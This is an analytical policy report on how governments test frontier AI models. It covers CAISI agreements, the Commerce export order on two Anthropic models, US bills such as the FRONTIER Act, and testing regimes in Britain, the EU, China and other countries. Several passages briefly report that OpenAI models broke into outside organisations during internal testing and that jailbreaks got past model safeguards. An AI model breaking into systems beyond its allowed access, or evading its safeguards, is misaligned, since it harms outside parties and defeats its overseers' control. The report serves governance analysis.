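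An agreement may also help a company sell to the government. CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration could give purchasing officials access to CAISI's findings. OpenAI apparently expects testing to affect sales. Its blueprint for federal AI rules includes a "procurement gate", which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, lists among the plan's most important requirements. Such a gate would presumably make government contracts depend on evaluations, and a company that had worked with CAISI for two years would pass more easily than a new competitor.

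Companies that sign also influence how the tests work. Microsoft, for example, is developing testing methods with NIST. These methods are voluntary now, but a later law or contract could adopt them, and any company would rather be tested with a method it helped write. NIST needs the companies' technical help, but their involvement gives outsiders a reason to check the methods.

The risks to developers are hard to measure. The law firm Pillsbury described the pre-release review under Executive Order 14409 as voluntary but "operationally consequential". It advised developers to examine the protections for confidentiality and intellectual property before sharing a model, and to keep clear records of their evaluations and release decisions. Such records help a careful company defend itself, but in a lawsuit they could also show when it learned of a flaw. The Congressional Research Service noted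 that participants might face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-team tests, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Delay is also a risk, because a competitor can release its own model in the meantime.

A developer should probably worry most that the government will use a finding against it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. A CAISI tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards works for the same secretary as the officials who can restrict the model. No published term of the agreements stops CAISI from passing the finding to those officials.

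### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label comes from procurement law and is usually meant to keep out suppliers whose products a foreign adversary might sabotage. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the Pentagon applied it after Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government had violated its constitutional rights, according to a press report carried by techyes. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company was still fighting the designation in court in June.

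The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model and apparently did not involve test results. But the resulting ill will seems to have affected CAISI. Straight Arrow News reported that Collin Burns lost the director's job in April because of ties to Anthropic. Former employees of leading developers are obvious candidates to run a testing centre, so such disputes make the centre's hiring problem worse.

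### Meta holds out

In June 2026 the administration was pressing Meta to submit its most capable models for security review. Officials did this by email, and the New York Times made the pressure public on 23 June, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails said. Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, described tense negotiations between Meta's policy staff and the Commerce Department.

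The two accounts differ on what the government wanted. Stanciuc connected the request to the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, while Kuo connected it to an agreement with CAISI. Kuo's account seems more likely, because Commerce runs CAISI but does not lead the review, and the agencies had not yet written the review's rules.

Meta later attended the White House meeting on the review framework on 4 August and signed a broader safety accord in September. Neither step commits it to give CAISI a model, and CAISI's announced agreements still cover only the other five developers. Meta may have signed an agreement with CAISI that hasn't been announced, since NIST disclosed the renegotiation with Anthropic and OpenAI only after it happened.

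Meta had stayed outside the agreements for almost two years after the first companies signed, apparently without any penalty. Anthropic was one of those first companies and gave government testers unusually deep access, but signing did not protect it, and it later faced the two harshest federal actions against any American developer. Two companies are too few to prove a pattern, and the Pentagon dispute had its own cause.

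### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

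The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never one this broad. Commerce also relied on the "deemed export" concept, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

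The legal basis looks weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the letter, which Bloomberg had published on 16 June, and found two main problems:

- The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China. The order covered foreign nationals from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.
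- A deemed export requires the release of technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect thousands of answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But distillation seems similar to reconstructing source code from a finished program. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet export rules do not treat giving someone the program as releasing its source code. Commerce also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This law fits the government's purpose better, but it does not settle whether using a model counts as an export.

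The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Three days later, after two weeks of intensive talks, Commerce allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Commerce later lifted the restrictions on both models. In a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Because Commerce withdrew the order, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

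There is no public evidence that a government evaluation led to the order. The reported concern was a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. Somebody must have tried the jailbreak on the model, so the order probably followed some kind of test, but neither Commerce nor Anthropic has attributed the finding to CAISI. Anthropic said that the problem was narrow and common to other models, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. CAISI gave OpenAI a technical account of the flaws it found in OpenAI's product, so the lack of a similar account here is weak evidence that the finding did not come from CAISI's usual work with developers. It almost certainly did not come from the NSA's new classified benchmark, which was not due until August.

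The order might lead a developer with a testing agreement to share its next model earlier, so that officials raise any concerns before customers depend on it. Or the developer might share less, because a confidential finding could lead to a worldwide shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were already worried about the government's willingness to intervene.

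OpenAI's next move fits the first possibility. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products on ninety minutes' notice. Companies that comply under these conditions are still legally acting voluntarily, but their cooperation is poor evidence that they think the testing is worthwhile.

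### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, was not one of the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

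1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

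Banks use a similar structure to manage financial risk. It is sensible because an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw shortly before a launch may hesitate to report it to the manager responsible. Under the accord, the finding can reach the board by other routes. A board committee that did its job could also help with undocumented fixes, because it would have to ask what happened to each finding.

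The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The third layer depends heavily on who the auditor is. The company presumably chooses and pays the auditor, and the published account includes no standard for independence or duty to publish the results. An auditor could also confirm that a company follows its own procedures without testing whether its model can help someone make a weapon.

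None of the four layers gives government testers a role. CAISI might qualify as an "external evaluator", but a company can satisfy the accord without it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, work that NIST normally coordinates. The government's remaining advantage is that it can run tests private auditors cannot, mainly those that need classified knowledge. It could also check whether the auditors' methods are sound. The accord allows for the possibility of Congress eventually turning its measures into law. By the time of the accord, several members of Congress had already written bills that would go further.

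### Three proposals for a law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her to support it, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The draft would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, roughly nine times its current funding. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal salary scale.

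Under the draft, CAISI would license private "independent verification organisations" rather than test every model itself, according to a *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one of these organisations, which would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Federal and state attorneys general could seek court orders against developers that broke the rules, but the summary lists no power to block a model simply because it was dangerous.

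In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower version of their bill, the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill before Congress that autumn. It keeps the licensed evaluators, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) includes no role for CAISI. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

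The evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This standard could be permissive. Suppose a model is expected to bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the expected benefit, so on a simple reading the model passes. An evaluator could give extra weight to disasters, but the definition doesn't require it.

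The bill's incentives for evaluators are better designed. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an evaluator can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, but can keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. Evaluators therefore have a strong reason to record problems in writing, even when the developer is paying them.

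The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one of several causes, such as weapons or loss of control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

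This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the June order, because Commerce cited military intelligence and national security instead, and a future secretary could do the same.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. In June the company had called for mandatory independent evaluation in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The bill would require outside evaluators, who would register with Commerce. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

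Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The risks that could justify an order were also narrower than in the FRONTIER Act. They covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but apparently not chemical or nuclear weapons.

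Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". This objection is convincing because the developer chooses the evaluator and would have little reason to pick a strict one. Hashim did say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI systems that do AI research.

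*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He also promised to revise the wording on overriding state laws. Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two products to a sudden order. But the draft would also make it harder for the government to stop any other developer, including a reckless one.

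| | Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private organisations licensed by CAISI | Private organisations licensed by a new Under Secretary | Private organisations that register and certify themselves |
| Is evaluation required? | Yes, above $500 million in revenue | Yes, for the largest developers; yearly audits for others | Yes |
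| Who can block a model | Courts, for breaches of the law | Secretary of Commerce, temporarily, with court review | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Role for CAISI | Licensing, standards and its own evaluations | None in the summary | None reported |
| State laws | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides laws on frontier AI safety | Overrides similar laws, with wording under revision |

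None of the three proposals would require a developer to give CAISI a model before release. Even if Congress passed one of them, the testing agreements would probably remain voluntary, and CAISI would still have to persuade companies to let it run tests that need classified knowledge.

The *FRONTIER Act* is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan, and its passage is uncertain. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote and wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

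Senators were negotiating a different bill that would impose a "duty of care" on developers and let the commerce secretary ask them to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block models. Semafor considered this bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The proposal closest to required government testing may be Senator Maria Cantwell's principles, released in October, which include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

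### Should testing be required?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to how much companies have shared. Anthropic, for example, gave testers live filter scores, which few lawmakers would have thought to require. A legal duty might lead companies' lawyers to hand over only what the law requires. But Congress could set a minimum and leave the agreements in place for everything beyond it. The June order has also weakened the case for voluntary testing, since developers now have reason to be guarded even when their cooperation is voluntary.

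Another objection to a legal requirement is that the tests are not ready. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that OpenAI's blueprint depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, and the same is true of most of the bills. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the FRONTIER Act as the answer because it licenses evaluators and leaves the technical details out of the law, so methods can improve. This only partly meets the objection, because the Under Secretary would still have to decide which methods were adequate and would have just 180 days to write the licensing rules. A duty to give testers access would be easier to start with, because it needs no agreed pass mark.

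The best argument for a requirement is that it would cover developers who won't volunteer. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline, and Meta's case shows that one can. A developer with something to hide is also the most likely to decline. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits, arguing in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. Nearly all the leading American developers already take part, and no American law would close the most worrying gap, foreign open-weight models. But the companies taking part now can change their minds, and a new developer may never sign.

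A law could also make the government more predictable. Just Security observed that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but one-off private directives like the one it sent to Anthropic. Critics can raise the serious concern that an administration willing to blacklist a company over a contract dispute might misuse a blocking power. But officials have already shown that they can shut down a model without such a law. The FRONTIER Act's time limits, written findings and court review would restrain them more than the present arrangement does, at least when they use the Act's blocking power.

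The case for requiring outside evaluation of the largest developers is stronger than the case against it. Congress should also deal with the conflict inside the Commerce Department. It could bar officials from using a confidential CAISI finding to restrict a model until the developer has had a short time to fix the problem, except in emergencies. Developers would then have less reason to hide weaknesses from the testers.

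## How other governments arrange testing

The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress is debating. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. China requires tests before a public launch, while Britain, like the United States, depends on companies' consent. The table compares who orders the testing, who does it, how testers get the model and what can happen after a bad result.

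| | Who instructs | Who tests | What gives access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President and commerce secretary | CAISI; security agencies for the classified test | Voluntary agreements | Advice |
| Britain | Ministers | AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Advice |
| European Union | The AI Act | AI Office, or experts it appoints | Legal power over models on the market | Orders to reduce risk, restriction, recall or fines |
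| Japan, Singapore, Canada | National governments | A public institute | Open models, public services or agreements | Advice |
| South Korea | Government, under a 2026 law | A public institute | Mostly cooperation | Advice, though a ministry can order companies to obey the law |
| China | Internet regulator | The company or a firm it hires, then officials | Approval needed for public launch | No launch until the company fixes the problem |

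### Britain

Britain's institute, AISI, started in 2023 inside the technology department. Ministers have since reorganised the departments, but AISI is still part of central government, and a minister can redirect it with a letter.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had told AISI to "take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they come from", whether open or closed. The letter did not mention China, but the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had alarmed Western governments a month earlier.

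Kyle directed AISI towards chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. He left bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. But he kept in AISI's remit the risk that models might escape human control, which Howard Lutnick left out of the risks he named for CAISI four months later. AISI's remit therefore changed less than CAISI's.

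It does not seem to have altered the testing agreements. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that AISI's work "won't change", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The same announcement included a new agreement with Anthropic, but this came from a separate unit, Sovereign AI, and was about using Anthropic's models in public services and science rather than testing them.

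Later agreements went beyond the new remit. In December 2025 Google DeepMind agreed to study with AISI how models affect people's emotions and the economy, and how to monitor the models' reasoning. Microsoft's 2026 agreement covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but also research on how conversational AI deals with users in sensitive contexts, which is hard to describe as national security. Neither side appears to have published the full testing agreements, so some clauses may have changed unnoticed. Still, no company or minister has described a renegotiation like the American one.

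In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI recent "core" frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not list Meta, xAI or Microsoft, whose agreement was only two months old.

Britain may also need the American government's cooperation. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not explain what the US government had contributed. Washington may have had to accept a foreign agency receiving models that might fall under Executive Order 14409. If so, AISI needs consent from both the developer and the US government.

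AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, roughly $80 million a year if ABC News's comparison of the two is right. Companies also contribute some money for research. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's fund of just over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund supports research into making models behave as intended and does not pay for tests of OpenAI's products. Even so, AISI should separate the people who raise this money from those who write its evaluations.

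AISI cannot act on a bad test result. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned on 18 November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British policy, including no legal right to examine models and no power to stop their release. In October Narayan told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control, but there was no frontier AI law he could use to enforce this.

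SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier promise to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. In October 2026 ministers tried a different route, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Smith (2026), in a critical article titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require them to run tests. It would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company relied on a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Three weeks after Smith's article, the committee still listed access powers among the gaps.

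Smith's main objection to a testing law is that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose prompt access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against a testing law, because Britain had no such law and other regulations or commercial decisions must explain the delays there. But the worry is reasonable, since a developer that dislikes British demands can launch elsewhere first.

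The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that making AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. Parliament could avoid this by giving a separate regulator the power of access. That regulator would ask AISI to run the test and then decide what to do about the result. Developers might still become more guarded with AISI, but its engineers would not impose fines.

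### The European Union

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and does not need a minister's instruction for each test. *Article 92* of the Act lets it evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer has not supplied enough information, or to investigate "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. A panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by sending the office an alert.

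The office can demand access to a model through an API (the connection that lets other software use it) or other technical means, and can ask for source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The office may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation, and may first talk to the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

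This is a stronger right than CAISI or AISI has, but it probably starts later. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On a plain reading, the office cannot use Article 92 to test an unreleased model the way AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It could demand access on the day the model launches, but a dangerous flaw is harder to fix by then.

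The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

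The EU's list of risks is longer than Britain's. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer whose model passed every security test could still face enforcement over manipulation or fundamental rights.

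A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, left the testing power largely unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the amendment was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

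That delay was partly due to European standards bodies. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are leading the writing of technical standards for high-risk systems. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so companies wanted the standards before the rules took effect. CEN and CENELEC do not test models. Europe has given that job to other organisations, whereas NIST both writes methods and houses a testing centre.

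For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice currently does much of what a standard would do. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it and Meta had not. Meta must still comply with the EU AI Act and show its compliance in some other way, so declining to sign the code has different consequences from declining an agreement with CAISI.

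So far, the AI Office has requested information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

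The European Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic became public in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests about incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations, and had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

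Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The exclusion for models still in development is an obvious difficulty in applying the Act, at least in OpenAI's case, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were under internal testing. The Commission could argue that a company's security failures during testing also matter to the safety of the models it sells.

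There is no public sign that the office has used Article 92 to evaluate a model itself. The requests could lead to an evaluation, because insufficient information is one of the two grounds for one. Staffing may limit how often the office does evaluations. Soares reported that the office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission wants to add 38 more. If all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. CAISI works with about 30 staff, but it does not have to build a legal case.

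### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

Japan's government opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on evaluation methods. Under Japan's AI law of May 2025, companies should cooperate with government policy but face no fines if they don't, so the institute relies on their voluntary cooperation almost as much as CAISI does.

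**South Korea.** The Korean institute opened in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. It worked with Singapore's institute to test whether AI agents would leak sensitive data while doing routine workplace tasks. A law in force since January 2026 gives the institute a legal basis and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their risks. The government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

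**Singapore.** The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Late that year, the government's media and technology regulator ran a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tested four models for cultural bias, in English and in their own languages. Britain removed bias from its institute's remit a few months later. Singapore, as a small multilingual country, has good reason to test for it, because American and British evaluators would be poorly placed to notice an insult that only a Malay speaker understands.

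**Canada.** The Canadian AI Safety Institute (also abbreviated CAISI) is part of the federal industry department. It opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and it runs much of its research through the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR. Its best-documented testing has been with other countries, including a 2025 exercise on whether models' safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Canada has no law requiring developers to give the institute access to their models, because a bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025.

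### China

China is the only country in this comparison where a developer generally has to pass a test before launching a chatbot to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the process. The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it, and officials then review the documents and usually try the service themselves. If they find a problem, the company has to fix it before launch.

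The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, wrote the detailed requirements. It issued them in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 text, a company had to:

- prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from undermining state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy
- check a sample of at least 1,000 questions by hand, with acceptable answers to at least 90%
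- refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that the model ought to refuse
- refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer

The last requirement stops companies from taking the easy way out and blocking every question about Chinese politics or history.

On 1,000 questions, a 90% score has a margin of error of about two points, so the result is statistically more precise than those of most cyber tests described earlier. But the test is much narrower. A model that gives acceptable answers to ordinary questions may still comply with a jailbreak, as DeepSeek's R1-0528 did in CAISI's tests. However, CAISI tested the downloaded model, while the filing covers a public service with its own filters.

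The requirements deal much more with what a model says than with what it enables someone to do. In its 2024 text, TC260 told developers to watch for longer-term dangers such as deception, self-copying and help with biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for them. The filing rules also exempt organisations that do not offer their service to the public in China. A developer could therefore complete the process without anyone testing whether its model can break into a network.

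On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If "whole life cycle" includes training and internal use, Chinese standards could cover the period before release, which the EU's definition seems to leave out. The announcement did not settle who would test for compliance.

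### The international network

Ten governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's purpose as strengthening the science behind evaluation.

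In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, so the change also made the network easier for the Trump administration to support. The new name is accurate, because the network works mainly on methods and has no power over developers.

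The standard way for measurement agencies to check whether laboratories agree is to send each one the same sample and calculate the spread of their results. The network has run three joint exercises that partly apply this method to AI.

In the first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. In the second, testers tried more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages on two open-weight models. The models' safeguards were uneven across languages and types of harm, and human reviewers sometimes judged answers differently from the AI model that marked them. In the third, in 2025, nine members tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking, mainly to learn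 how to run such tests.

None of these exercises produced a simple figure for how closely two institutes would agree about the same model. The language exercise could not have done so, because a low score in Telugu might reflect the model, the translation or the marker. A proper comparison would keep the model version, prompts, settings and marking rules fixed, and change only the institute running the test.

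Even two perfect laboratories would disagree if they wrote their own questions. Suppose a model can solve 45% of all hacking challenges at a certain level, and two institutes each test it on their own random set of 40. The difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11,

so a gap of up to about 22 percentage points could be pure chance. One government might report 35% and another 55% without either having made a mistake. Sharing the same challenges removes most of this difference, but makes it more likely that somebody leaks them.

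NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* has since introduced a list of practices for automated evaluations that the members agree on, and questions that remain open. A later meeting in Seoul produced another document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. These documents should make reports easier to compare, but two institutes that follow good practice can still give a model different amounts of time, which matters a great deal for a hacking test.

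Two countries can share more with each other than with the whole network. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to exchange research findings and information about frontier models' capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A smaller institute gains a lot from this, since Australia could hardly build every test AISI already has.

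### Can one test satisfy several governments?

Friendly governments with similar concerns can cover much of what they each need to test with one joint test. The American and British institutes tested o1 together in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. A developer could give both institutes the same version of a model, let them share the hacking and biology tests, and answer each technical question once. This is especially useful before a launch, when the company might not allow enough time for two separate four-day tests.

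But governments that test a model together need permission to share the results. Canada or Japan might want to see a confidential report to AISI, and nothing published about the testing agreements shows whether AISI may pass it on. Classified tests are even harder to use jointly, because the NSA is unlikely to give its questions to ten countries, and a foreign government may not accept a result that it cannot examine.

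A good British report would probably help a developer with the EU's AI Office, since Virkkunen mentioned external evaluation among the subjects of the office's requests. It could not replace the office's own judgement, because the EU's AI Act also covers subjects that AISI does not test, such as fundamental rights, and lets the office run its own evaluation if it is unconvinced. If the developer changed the model between the British test and launch, it would also have to show that the changes did not matter in order to reuse the result.

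No single test of political content could satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. CAISI treats agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives as a defect, while China's rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A model's answer to a question about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, for example, is very unlikely to meet both standards. A company selling in both countries would need different filters or different models, and each government would have to test the version its own citizens use.

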